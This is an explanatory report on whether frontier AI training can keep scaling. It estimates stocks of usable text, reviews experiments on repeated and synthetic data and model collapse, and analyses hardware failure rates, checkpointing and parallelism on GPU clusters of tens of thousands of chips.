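There is probably enough text for one more tenfold increase in the size of training runs, and perhaps for two. That makes it hard to blame the disappointments of 2025 on the total amount of text available. Behemoth's data mixture was only about a tenth of the estimated stock. Progress would not stop when the text ran out, either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding parameters while keeping the training data at 300 trillion tokens could bring gains equivalent to about two more tenfold increases before levelling off.

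### All text, good text and the right text

People who say that text is running out may mean all text, good text, or text about the work that customers pay for. The total supply of text is nowhere near running out. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024. Scaling this estimate by the number of internet users in each earlier year and adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion tokens, including text on pages that search engines cannot reach.

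Good text is much scarcer, with 51 to 204 trillion tokens passing the quality filter. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens would be 18% to 71% of that if they were all distinct human text.

Text on valuable subjects is even scarcer. Educating Silicon estimates that all academic articles ever published come to about 1 trillion tokens, all public code to 0.8 trillion and the patents in Google's collection to 0.2 trillion. Together they equal less than 6% of Qwen3's training data. Researchers publish four to five million papers a year, which adds less than 3% to the stock, far too little for a run ten times larger. A company that already has the papers must repeat them or use other data to fill the new run.

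The company could then have plenty of text, meet its loss forecast and still get a model that is little better at chemistry or contract law. Companies don't publish their data mixtures in enough detail to show whether this has happened, but of the explanations that blame data, this one fits the numbers best.

Long documents are also rare. By the averages above, a web page has about 1,750 tokens, an academic paper about 6,000 and a book about 120,000. DeepSeek's V4 models accept a million tokens at once, or about eight books, and few people have written a single coherent document of that length. Educating Silicon estimates that all the books ever published total about 21 trillion tokens, but most are hard to get. Google has scanned about 40 million of an estimated 180 million titles, and the largest pirate libraries hold about 31 million.

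But a small amount of the right text can be very valuable. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek began reasoning training for its R1 model with only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI expects such problems, and code in programming languages with little public code, to become more valuable as scaling continues.

### Text that companies can no longer collect

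All of these estimates count text whether or not its owners allow anyone to train on it. Website owners can disallow crawlers in a file called robots.txt or ban crawling in their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) measured both kinds of restriction for C4, a widely used collection of web text. In a single year, new robots.txt rules put about 5% of all C4 tokens off limits, and 28% of the tokens from its most critical and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

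The quantity of text lost matters little. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, losing 5% of the stock brings exhaustion forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% brings it forward by about eight months. The 28% is more worrying because it covers the sites a company would least like to lose.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also expects copyright restrictions to have little effect on the total amount of usable text, partly because publishers sell licences. OpenAI, for example, has made agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. But the report warns that restrictions may fall hardest on books and reputable news. DeepSeek, too, now names licensed data alongside public web data as a main source for pretraining. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gives a sense of how much text would remain if companies could use only what is clearly free. It collects 8 terabytes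 of public-domain and openly licensed text, which at 4 bytes per token is about 2 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of what Llama 3 used.

New crawls also contain less human writing than their size suggests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share is growing faster each year. Villalobos and colleagues assumed the web's stock of text would grow by up to 10% a year. If models write much of the new text, the stock of human-written text may hardly be growing.

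### Video, private messages and conversations with users

Arguments that the stock of usable data is larger than it looks usually start with video. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video and a similar number of images. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is roughly 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the indexed web's text. Epoch projects 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion usable tokens across all types of data by 2030, a range that reflects uncertainty about quality, repetition and encoding.

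The range is so wide partly because the number of tokens in a video depends on how it is encoded. One model that Epoch AI mentions encodes each image as 1,024 tokens, which would multiply the token count for the same images by almost 50 without adding any information. It is also unclear whether training on more video makes a model better at writing or reasoning, and Epoch AI found little research on the question.

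Transcripts avoid that problem, but they supply far less text. Educating Silicon assumes that a quarter of YouTube's 14.7 billion public videos contain useful speech. At an average of about ten minutes each and 140 words a minute, these videos yield 7 trillion tokens, a fifth of Qwen3's dataset. The transcripts are valuable for their content, and Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, single out those of lectures as an excellent source. They also report that the other leading labs use YouTube data while Meta does not.

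Private text is the largest reserve by far. Educating Silicon estimates that there are 1,200 trillion tokens of stored email and 650 trillion of instant messages. Training on this text would gravely violate people's privacy and invite lawsuits. The text is also split among competing companies, and much of it is poor training material. The average WhatsApp message, for example, has fewer than six words. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that even if a single company could use the text on all closed platforms and messaging apps, it would run out of data only about a year and a half later than it otherwise would.

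Conversations with chatbots are easier for AI companies to get, since they already store many of them. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, but those words are synthetic data. Users' messages are new human text, and their corrections and follow-up questions may be especially useful, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much users write.

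A company could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

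## Experiments on training when data runs short

A company that has run out of fresh text can train on the same text again, change its methods to get more from each token, or have a model write more text. Researchers test these options by training small models on a small part of a large text collection, so they can check how much better fresh text would have done. The weakness of these tests is their small scale. Most of the models have fewer than 3 billion parameters, and even the largest experiments used about 1/100,000 of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

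### Training on the same text again

Most later work builds on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the data. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained once on 178 billion different tokens, while an identical model was trained on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss on unseen text was 0.5% higher. That difference is small, but making a balanced run ten times larger lowers the total loss by only about 1.5%.

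They summarised the results with a formula for effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much as the repeated ones. It assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which is approximately

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant estimated at 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

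Suppose a company used all of its 8.2 trillion tokens in its last run and now wants to use ten times the compute. A balanced run needs 25.8 trillion tokens, or 3.16 passes, so R is 2.16:

D′ = 8.2 × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−2.16/15.4))] ≈ 24.7 trillion.

Losing about a trillion effective tokens would raise the predicted loss by less than 0.001 nats, compared with an expected reduction of 0.028 nats. A run with a hundred times the compute would need ten passes over the company's text. Those 82 trillion tokens, counting repeats, would be worth only 64 trillion fresh ones. However many passes the company makes, its text can be worth at most 16.4 times its size in fresh text.

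This formula has no way to show repetition doing harm. In practice a model can overfit, which means that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which this had clearly happened when they fitted the formula. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept such runs. They trained hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and added a penalty for overfitting to the ordinary scaling law. The simplest version is

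penalty = P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Repetition therefore does more harm to a larger model, or with a smaller data set.

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula favors using most of the extra compute for more passes over the data, while Lovelace and colleagues' favors a larger model and fewer passes once compute has far outgrown the data. Lovelace and colleagues tested both by training the models that each formula predicted would be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the Muennighoff formula led to a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, which had a perplexity of 19.3. The Lovelace formula led to one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which had a lower perplexity of 17.7. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team had fitted to DeepMind's experiments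 instead of its own. With refitted constants, the data from Muennighoff's team also support training a larger model for fewer passes.

The penalty should be smaller in a frontier run, which would have fewer parameters per unique token. The winning model in that test had more than four parameters per unique token, while the company in the example above would train about 1.3 trillion parameters on 8.2 trillion tokens, or 0.16 parameters per token. At that ratio, the simple formula predicts a penalty about 26 times smaller. But even a penalty of 0.01 nats would cancel a third of the gain from ten times the compute, and nobody has published a measurement of the penalty at that scale.

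These experiments also repeat the whole data set, but a company would mostly repeat the parts it is short of, such as scientific papers. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes mixtures of one unlimited source and several scarce ones as under-explored.

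Code can also make up for a shortage of text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of an 84-billion-token data set with Python code, and their 4.2-billion-parameter models did no worse on 19 language tasks. They concluded that doubling a data set with code and then training on it four times could be as good as having eight times the text. This works for small data sets, but there is far too little public code to double the text of a frontier run.

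### Using more compute on each token

One pass over the data leaves a lot unlearned. On 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss by using many more passes and parameters, at about 7,000 times the compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how far this approach can go with unlimited compute.

The experiments started with 200 million tokens of web text and the usual training settings. Even with the best number of passes over the data for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay is a standard technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which makes memorising harder. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, every increase in size improved results, and the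 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the usual recipe would with 2.09 times the data.

Training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions helped more. Five such models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as training on 3.75 times as much data. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The improvement was similar with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion training tokens.

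Running a group of models takes a lot of computation, but Kim and colleagues found that distillation can remove most of it. They generated text with eight models of 300 million parameters each, then trained a single model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original data. The single model kept 83% of the group's improvement.

The researchers also tried the methods on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B. Eight copies trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged together had a mean score of 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One copy trained on all 73 billion tokens had a mean score of 39.2%. This is the paper's most practical result, because it concerns a specialist subject and a useful model. But the comparison overstates the benefit of averaging. Smaller batches and repeated data had already raised a single copy's score from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the copy trained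 on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, with neither change.

The main problem for a frontier company is compute. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 200 million tokens has seven parameters per token. Keeping that ratio with 30 trillion tokens would require 210 trillion parameters. With the eight passes that Kim and colleagues used, training would take about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 300 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

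Strong weight decay may not help much in less extreme cases either. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, but made models worse when they read their data only once. It began to help at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP with 250 million unique tokens, and at about 10^19 FLOP with 500 million. Both are more than 100 times the compute of a balanced single-pass run on the same text. A company with only ten times the compute of such a run might gain nothing.

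### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict text from left to right. A masked diffusion model is instead trained on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, which it predicts from the tokens on both sides. Each pass over a passage hides different tokens, so the model has new predictions to make each time.

In 2025, diffusion models seemed to have a major advantage over autoregressive models when data is short. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. After one pass over 100 million tokens, the diffusion model was far behind, with a loss of 10.65 against the autoregressive model's 7.07. But the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, while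 the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and had still not overfitted. For diffusion models, repeated text remained almost as good as fresh text for about 100 passes, compared with four for autoregressive models.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in larger models. A 1-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. In another experiment, two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on coding tests.

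Much of this advantage disappeared once researchers tuned the autoregressive models for repeated data. Both groups had used the usual weight decay in their comparisons. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with models of 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, at 3.60 against 3.88 for the autoregressive model. With strong weight decay, the autoregressive model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. Those results are roughly equal, because the figure for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss.

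*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also attributes the advantage mainly to hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can match it with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the input or network) and weight decay. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found no benefit from hiding tokens in autoregressive models, but they had not used strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues combined the two methods and found that hiding tokens added a modest further gain, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data.

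Diffusion is also a poor solution to a data shortage at the frontier. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the compute above which diffusion models outperform autoregressive ones. This threshold rises slightly faster than the square of the number of unique tokens. At 30 trillion tokens it is about 4 × 10^31 FLOP, some 40,000 times the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. That figure could be off by a factor of ten or more, but it suggests that diffusion is better suited to rare languages and small specialist collections.

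A side experiment by Ni and colleagues may matter more to frontier companies, since many of their models are mixtures of experts. When trained on 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times, an autoregressive mixture of experts with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, did worse than ordinary models with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. If very large mixtures of experts also do worse than ordinary models after a few passes through the data, the experiments on ordinary models underestimate the risk of repetition for them.

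### Rewriting real text

A company can also use a language model to rewrite its training documents, for example as encyclopedia articles, tutorials or lists of questions and answers. A rewrite keeps most of the facts but changes the wording, so training on it is less repetitive than training on the original again.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million real tokens and up to 32 rewrites of each document. The loss on real web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to training on 1.48 times as much real data, and then seemed to level off. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this multiple to 1.64. Inserting model-written explanations between the parts of the original document raised it to 1.80.

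But the rewriter was Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on tens of thousands of times more data, so some of the gain may have come from its outside knowledge. A company building the world's best model has no better model to rewrite its data.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested a situation closer to that company's. For each model they wanted to train, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens, then taught it to rewrite using only 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. At all four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, a mixture of real text and rewrites beat the best run on real text alone, so rewrites help even when almost no new knowledge comes in from outside.

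The best share of rewritten text depended on how much compute was available relative to the data. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share was 13% with enough compute for three passes over the real text, and 71% with enough for 24. On question-answering tests, real text alone was still best at six passes. Generating each rewritten token takes about 4 FLOP per parameter of the rewriting model, including reading the original, while training on it takes 6 FLOP per parameter of the new model.

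### How much of the mixture can be synthetic?

When real text is plentiful, the best share of rewrites for general web text is about a third. In their largest test, Roberts and colleagues trained 22-billion-parameter models with 10^22 FLOP and four different shares of rewrites. They measured loss in bits per byte, which allows comparisons between models with different tokens. The model with 32% rewrites had a loss of 0.983, against 1.061 for real text alone, and beat the models with 50% and 100%. They had used a scaling law to predict the best share from much smaller runs.

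*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports a similar best share, about 30%, for high-quality rewrites mixed with ordinary web text. For textbook-style material, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller tests. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), most question-answering scores peaked at about 75 billion synthetic tokens and then fell, although the loss on two collections of real text kept improving. The right amount depends on the kind of synthetic text and how researchers judge the result.

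Roberts and colleagues got their best results on mathematics and code by training on rewrites alone, probably because the rewriting model had been trained on mathematics and code collections that the real text lacked. The finding is useful to a company catching up with a better model, but it offers little evidence about how to get more from a fixed supply of text.

Forecasts from small models have already been wrong about paraphrasing training data. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2026 projection, based on models of up to 600 million parameters, that paraphrasing should stop helping beyond 7 billion parameters. It clearly helped their 22-billion-parameter model. But an outside model trained with about ten times as much compute did the paraphrasing in that test, so paraphrasing without an outside model remains untested above 3 billion parameters.

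### Model collapse

Training on synthetic text can also make models much worse. If each new model learns only from the previous model's text, quality falls with every generation. Shumailov and colleagues named this "model collapse", and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) credits their work with showing that this decline is inevitable.

Rare facts are easily lost when models train on the output of earlier models. If a model generates a training set in which an unusual fact should appear once on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. Ordinary errors also build up, because each model trains on the previous one's mistakes.

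The result changes if researchers add the synthetic text to the real text instead of replacing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves this for linear models, a much simpler kind than language models. When each generation replaces the data, it adds one unit of squared error, so ten generations have ten units. When the data accumulate, the tenth generation's new text is only a tenth of the total. Its new errors shrink tenfold, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks a hundredfold. The total is

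1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

Researchers still argue about whether a small amount of synthetic data does harm. *Position* (2025) disputes one group's view that mixing in real data does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks almost to zero. It points out that error can stay limited when data accumulate, even as the share of real data falls towards zero. Much of the dispute is about definitions. An error that stops growing at 1.64 times its original size is not a collapse, but a company would still want to avoid it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues from theory that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

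The pretraining experiments support the less alarming view, at least for one generation. In one experiment from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, a model with 300 million parameters generated text for a new model of the same size. The new model trained on a mixture of this text and the real data, and it outperformed the first model. Kim and colleagues also criticise earlier evidence for accumulating data, because those comparisons did not match the amount of data or compute.

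Companies can keep the text they collected years ago, so collapse in the strict sense probably doesn't explain the disappointing models of 2025. AI-written text in new web pages is a more realistic concern, because it makes it harder for a company to control how much of its training data is synthetic.

### How far a fixed supply could stretch

The table gives each method's measured benefit as a multiple of unique data. The figures start from different baselines, so multiplying them all together would exaggerate the total.

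| Method | Worth in unique data | Largest test behind the figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 3.7× | 8.7 billion parameters, 44 billion tokens | One pass |
| Strong weight decay | 2.1× | 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million tokens | Repetition with usual weight decay |
| Strong weight decay, five models | 3.75× | 1.4 billion parameters each, 200 million tokens | Repetition with usual weight decay |
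| Diffusion | about 3× | 1 billion parameters, 500 million tokens | Repetition with usual weight decay |
| Hiding tokens | about 1.3× | 1.4 billion parameters, 400 million tokens | Repetition with strong weight decay |
| Rewriting | 1.5× to 1.8× | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | Repetition with strong weight decay |

Repetition is the cheapest method and has the best evidence, but the usual estimate of the stock already includes it. Villalobos and colleagues set their limit at five, although the 2023 experiments suggested a maximum of up to 15, because going that far would waste too much compute. Only the other methods would add to the 300 trillion tokens in their forecast. If strong weight decay doubled the value of the text and rewriting added half as much again, the effect would equal having three times the data. That is enough for about one more tenfold increase in compute,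 with model size and data growing in proportion. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that gains measured on 200 million tokens would hold at 100,000 times that amount or more, and that the company has enough compute to achieve them.

It is also unclear how much a data shortage hurts very large models. In the Chinchilla formula, having less data raises the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size, and a company that adds parameters without adding text gets 86% of the gain from a balanced run. Xu and colleagues found that having less data raised the loss more for larger models. If that holds at the frontier, the company will get less than 86%.

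Their own formula, in which the two effects interact, predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with about a fifth of the Chinchilla formula's error. Extrapolated to a model of unlimited size and 30 trillion tokens, it gives a loss of 0.93 nats. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to their 2025 results, which used text from the same web collection, and those curves never fall below about 1.9 nats, however much data is added. The two forecasts differ by about one nat, roughly 35 times the reduction in loss expected from ten times the compute.

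## Failure records from clusters of tens of thousands of chips

A company with enough good text can still lose much of a training run to broken hardware. Pretraining is usually synchronous: every chip works on its part of the same batch, and none can start the next batch until all have combined their corrections. If one chip stops, the rest have to wait. The usual remedy is to shut down the whole job, replace the faulty machine and reload the last checkpoint on every chip. Even small clusters have this problem. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week while training K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, on only 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare machines ready for the 60 in use.

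### How often a large cluster fails

If chips fail independently and at the same rate, the average time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips:

time between failures (cluster) = time between failures (one chip) ÷ number of chips.

A typical GPU runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, or about 9 to 11 years, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). A cluster of 16,384 such GPUs would have a GPU failure every five or six hours.

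The best-known public record comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024. The job stopped 466 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had planned 47 of those stops for firmware upgrades and similar work. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. According to Meta's log, GPU faults caused 268 of the unexpected stops (64%), or one every 4.8 hours. That is about one GPU fault per 79,000 GPU-hours, close to the typical figure.

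Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Engineers call this share effective training time or goodput, although they don't all count the same losses. Software handled nearly all the failures, and people had to do significant work on only three.

The proportional rule also fits some smaller runs. At Llama 3's rate, a cluster of 384 GPUs would have 1.3 failures a week. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one or two GPU failures a week on a cluster of that size during the training of BLOOM, an older open model. But the number of chips is clearly not all that matters, because training of Meta's earlier OPT model was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks on 992 GPUs, when the rule predicts about seven.

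At Llama 3's failure rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes. Meta later recorded one lower rate and one higher. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours, compared with one every 1.6 hours at Llama 3's rate. The causes had also changed, partly because Meta had fixed specific GPU faults and removed malfunctioning chips more aggressively.

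| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 35% | 7% |
| GPU memory | 17% | 23% |
| Devices on a server's internal connections | negligible | 18% |
| Software bug | 13% | 7% |
| Network switch or cable | 8% | 5% |
| Server maintenance | 8% | 6% |

If the later job's failure rate per GPU held at 100,000 GPUs, a failure would occur every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the actual interval at 18 minutes, so failures are nearly three times as frequent. The proportional rule can therefore be too optimistic, perhaps because the largest clusters also have newer hardware and more complicated networks.

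### Saving and restarting

A failure costs a run the time it takes to restart, plus all the work since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces the lost work, but training may have to pause for each save. Suppose a save takes S seconds, the run saves every T seconds and failures come every M seconds on average. Saving takes up S/T of the time. The average failure comes halfway between two saves, so redoing lost work takes up T/(2M). The total is smallest when these two costs are equal, which gives the standard rule

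T = √(2 × S × M).

In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) measured about 24 seconds to save the 232-gigabyte checkpoint of a model with 20 billion parameters. A frontier model's checkpoint is much larger, but more machines share the work of writing it, so the example below uses 24 seconds for both clusters. The assumed restart time is 5 minutes for the smaller cluster, close to the 307 seconds that *MoFa* (2025) gives for restarting a whole job, and 10 minutes for the larger one, the time Salpekar and colleagues measured at about 98,000 GPUs. The example uses Llama 3's failure rate.

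| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best interval between saves | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time spent saving | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| Time spent redoing lost work | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| Time spent restarting | 2.7% | 33% |
| Time left for new training | 91% | 51% |

The result for the smaller cluster is close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3, although the inputs come from other systems. The larger cluster loses half its time, so it does only about 3.4 times as much useful training with six times as many GPUs. Faster saves would help a little, but most of the loss comes from restarting.

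Meta's own calculation gives a worse result because it uses a rate of one failure every 18 minutes. If every failure stops the cluster for 10 minutes, that leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. This doesn't count the work lost since the last checkpoint. Meta's newer system writes a checkpoint to permanent storage about every 33 minutes. With that interval and the old way of restarting, only about one attempt in six would reach the next checkpoint.

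Restarts take longer on larger clusters partly because the chips have to reconnect. In Meta's tests, reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding replacement machines could take another five minutes if none were on standby. The first batch after a restart also took up to several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

Some of this delay comes from software not designed for such large clusters. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, found that Nvidia's standard communication library, which moves data between chips, took more than four minutes to set up 96,000 GPUs, partly because the work of mapping the network grew with the square of the number of chips. Their replacement library made the main part of the set-up as much as 11 times faster.

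### Training through failures

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reduced lost training time mainly by restarting faster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. The company's system keeps tested spare machines running, four for a cluster of 1,024, so that a replacement can join quickly. It also saves the model's state after every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. If the software can't quickly tell which machine is broken, it removes a group of about eight, even though six or seven of them usually work.

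The ByteDance engineers also kept changing the training code during long runs. On 16,384 GPUs, stopping and rescheduling the whole job for each change took 768 seconds, while updating the code on the same machines took 65 seconds.

The 97% would be much harder to match on a larger cluster, where failures would be more frequent. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 9,600 GPUs would have a failure about every five hours, so even a 10-minute restart after each one would take up only 3% of the time.

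Meta therefore built a system for 100,000 GPUs in which most of the cluster keeps training when a chip fails. Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. If one group fails, the other 11 drop it and continue with a smaller batch. When the failed group is ready to return, it copies the current state from a healthy group while the others train on the next batch. It contributes a correction of zero for that batch but receives the other groups' corrections, so all 12 copies match again.

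Meta estimates that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80% if each failure stalls training for three minutes. In the only full-scale test, training stalled for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when the group came back. With those stalls, effective training time would be about 72%. The team traced 90 seconds of the stall to a bug and a fault in its power controls. It devised fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test at full scale.

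Dropping a group changes how much data the model sees in each step, which could affect the model's quality. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs, using models with 3 billion active parameters and 500 billion tokens of text. Even when they stopped three groups at once for thousands of steps, the loss and test scores fluctuated only briefly before returning to normal. This is good evidence that the method is safe for small models, and the short full-scale test showed no sign of a problem.

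Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for several steps without waiting for the others. A central program merges the changes from whichever groups are ready. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, goodput was 18% when any failure stopped the whole job, 40% when the job could continue on fewer chips after a pause, and 86% with 16 independent groups.

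These simulations assume that each chip fails once a year, about six times as often as in the Llama 3 run, but that the cluster can reorganise itself in tens of seconds, far faster than Meta's 10-minute restarts. To test the quality of the resulting models, the team trained on thousands of real chips while imitating the failures of a larger cluster. The models did about as well as those from ordinary training.

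It is hard to tell which recovery method is best. *SPARe* (2026) combines checkpoints with redundant calculations and reports that this improved training time by 40% to 50% over older methods, but only on a simulated cluster of 600,000 GPUs. According to *FailBench* (2026), no earlier published study had compared recovery methods on the same cluster with the same failures. The percentages from ByteDance, Meta and Google come from different hardware and leave out different overheads.

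### Splitting a model across chips

Large clusters can also waste time when nothing breaks, because the chips spend too long exchanging data. This exchange is necessary because no single chip can hold a frontier model. In Foreman's example, each parameter takes up 16 bytes during training: 4 for the parameter, 4 for its correction and 8 for running averages that the training method keeps. At that rate, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs 32 terabytes, the full memory of 400 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

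Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work among chips. With data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. In a "sharded" version, each chip saves memory by storing only a slice of each layer and collecting the rest just before using it. Tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside a layer, so the chips must exchange results within every layer. With pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and each passes its results to the chip holding the next ones. Meta kept Llama 3's tensor parallelism within single servers, where connections are fastest, and used data parallelism across the longest distances.

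Adding chips while keeping the batch size the same speeds up the calculations much more than the communication. By the 6ND rule, a model of Llama 3's size, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP for each batch of 16 million tokens. If each GPU performs 400 trillion FLOP per second, 16,384 GPUs finish the calculations in 5.9 seconds.

With sharded data parallelism alone, each server has to exchange roughly three numbers per parameter for every batch. At two bytes per number and 400 gigabytes per second, the speed of the network links in ByteDance's machines, this takes 6.1 seconds. The calculations take about as long, and the GPUs can calculate and communicate at the same time. With 100,000 GPUs, the calculations take only 1 second but the communication still takes about 6, so the GPUs would be idle for most of the run.

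Pipeline parallelism reduces this traffic, because each chip handles only some of the layers. But the chips with the last layers have nothing to do at the start of each batch, and the chips with the first layers have nothing to do at the end. Engineers shorten these gaps by cutting the batch into pieces and sending them through one after another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle time to working time as

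(P − 1)/(V × K),

where P is the number of stages in the pipeline, V is the number of separate blocks of layers at each stage and K is the number of pieces. With 16 stages, 4 blocks and 60 pieces, the ratio is 6%. If the company adds chips until six times as many copies of the model share the same batch, each copy gets only 10 pieces and the ratio rises to 38%.

Larger batches would ease both problems, but Foreman warns that beyond a critical size, they hardly reduce the number of steps and make training less stable. Better software also helps. Si and colleagues shortened each training step of Llama 4 models by up to 12% and almost halved the roughly 10 gigabytes of memory that the standard library had used on each GPU.

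### Training across several sites

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs usually needs more than one building, which slows communication. In Meta's network, a message to another rack nearby takes 7 times as long as one within the same rack, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Meta can still train across buildings by keeping each copy of the model within one building, so that only the combined corrections travel between buildings.

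Meta's newer Prometheus cluster is much more spread out, with 27 data centres on six campuses. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) put the delay within one networked region at 1 to 10 microseconds. Over 100 kilometres it is at least 500 microseconds, the time light takes to travel that far through fibre. They expect Meta to keep synchronous pretraining within one region and spread reinforcement learning more widely, since attempts at problems can run independently at different sites.

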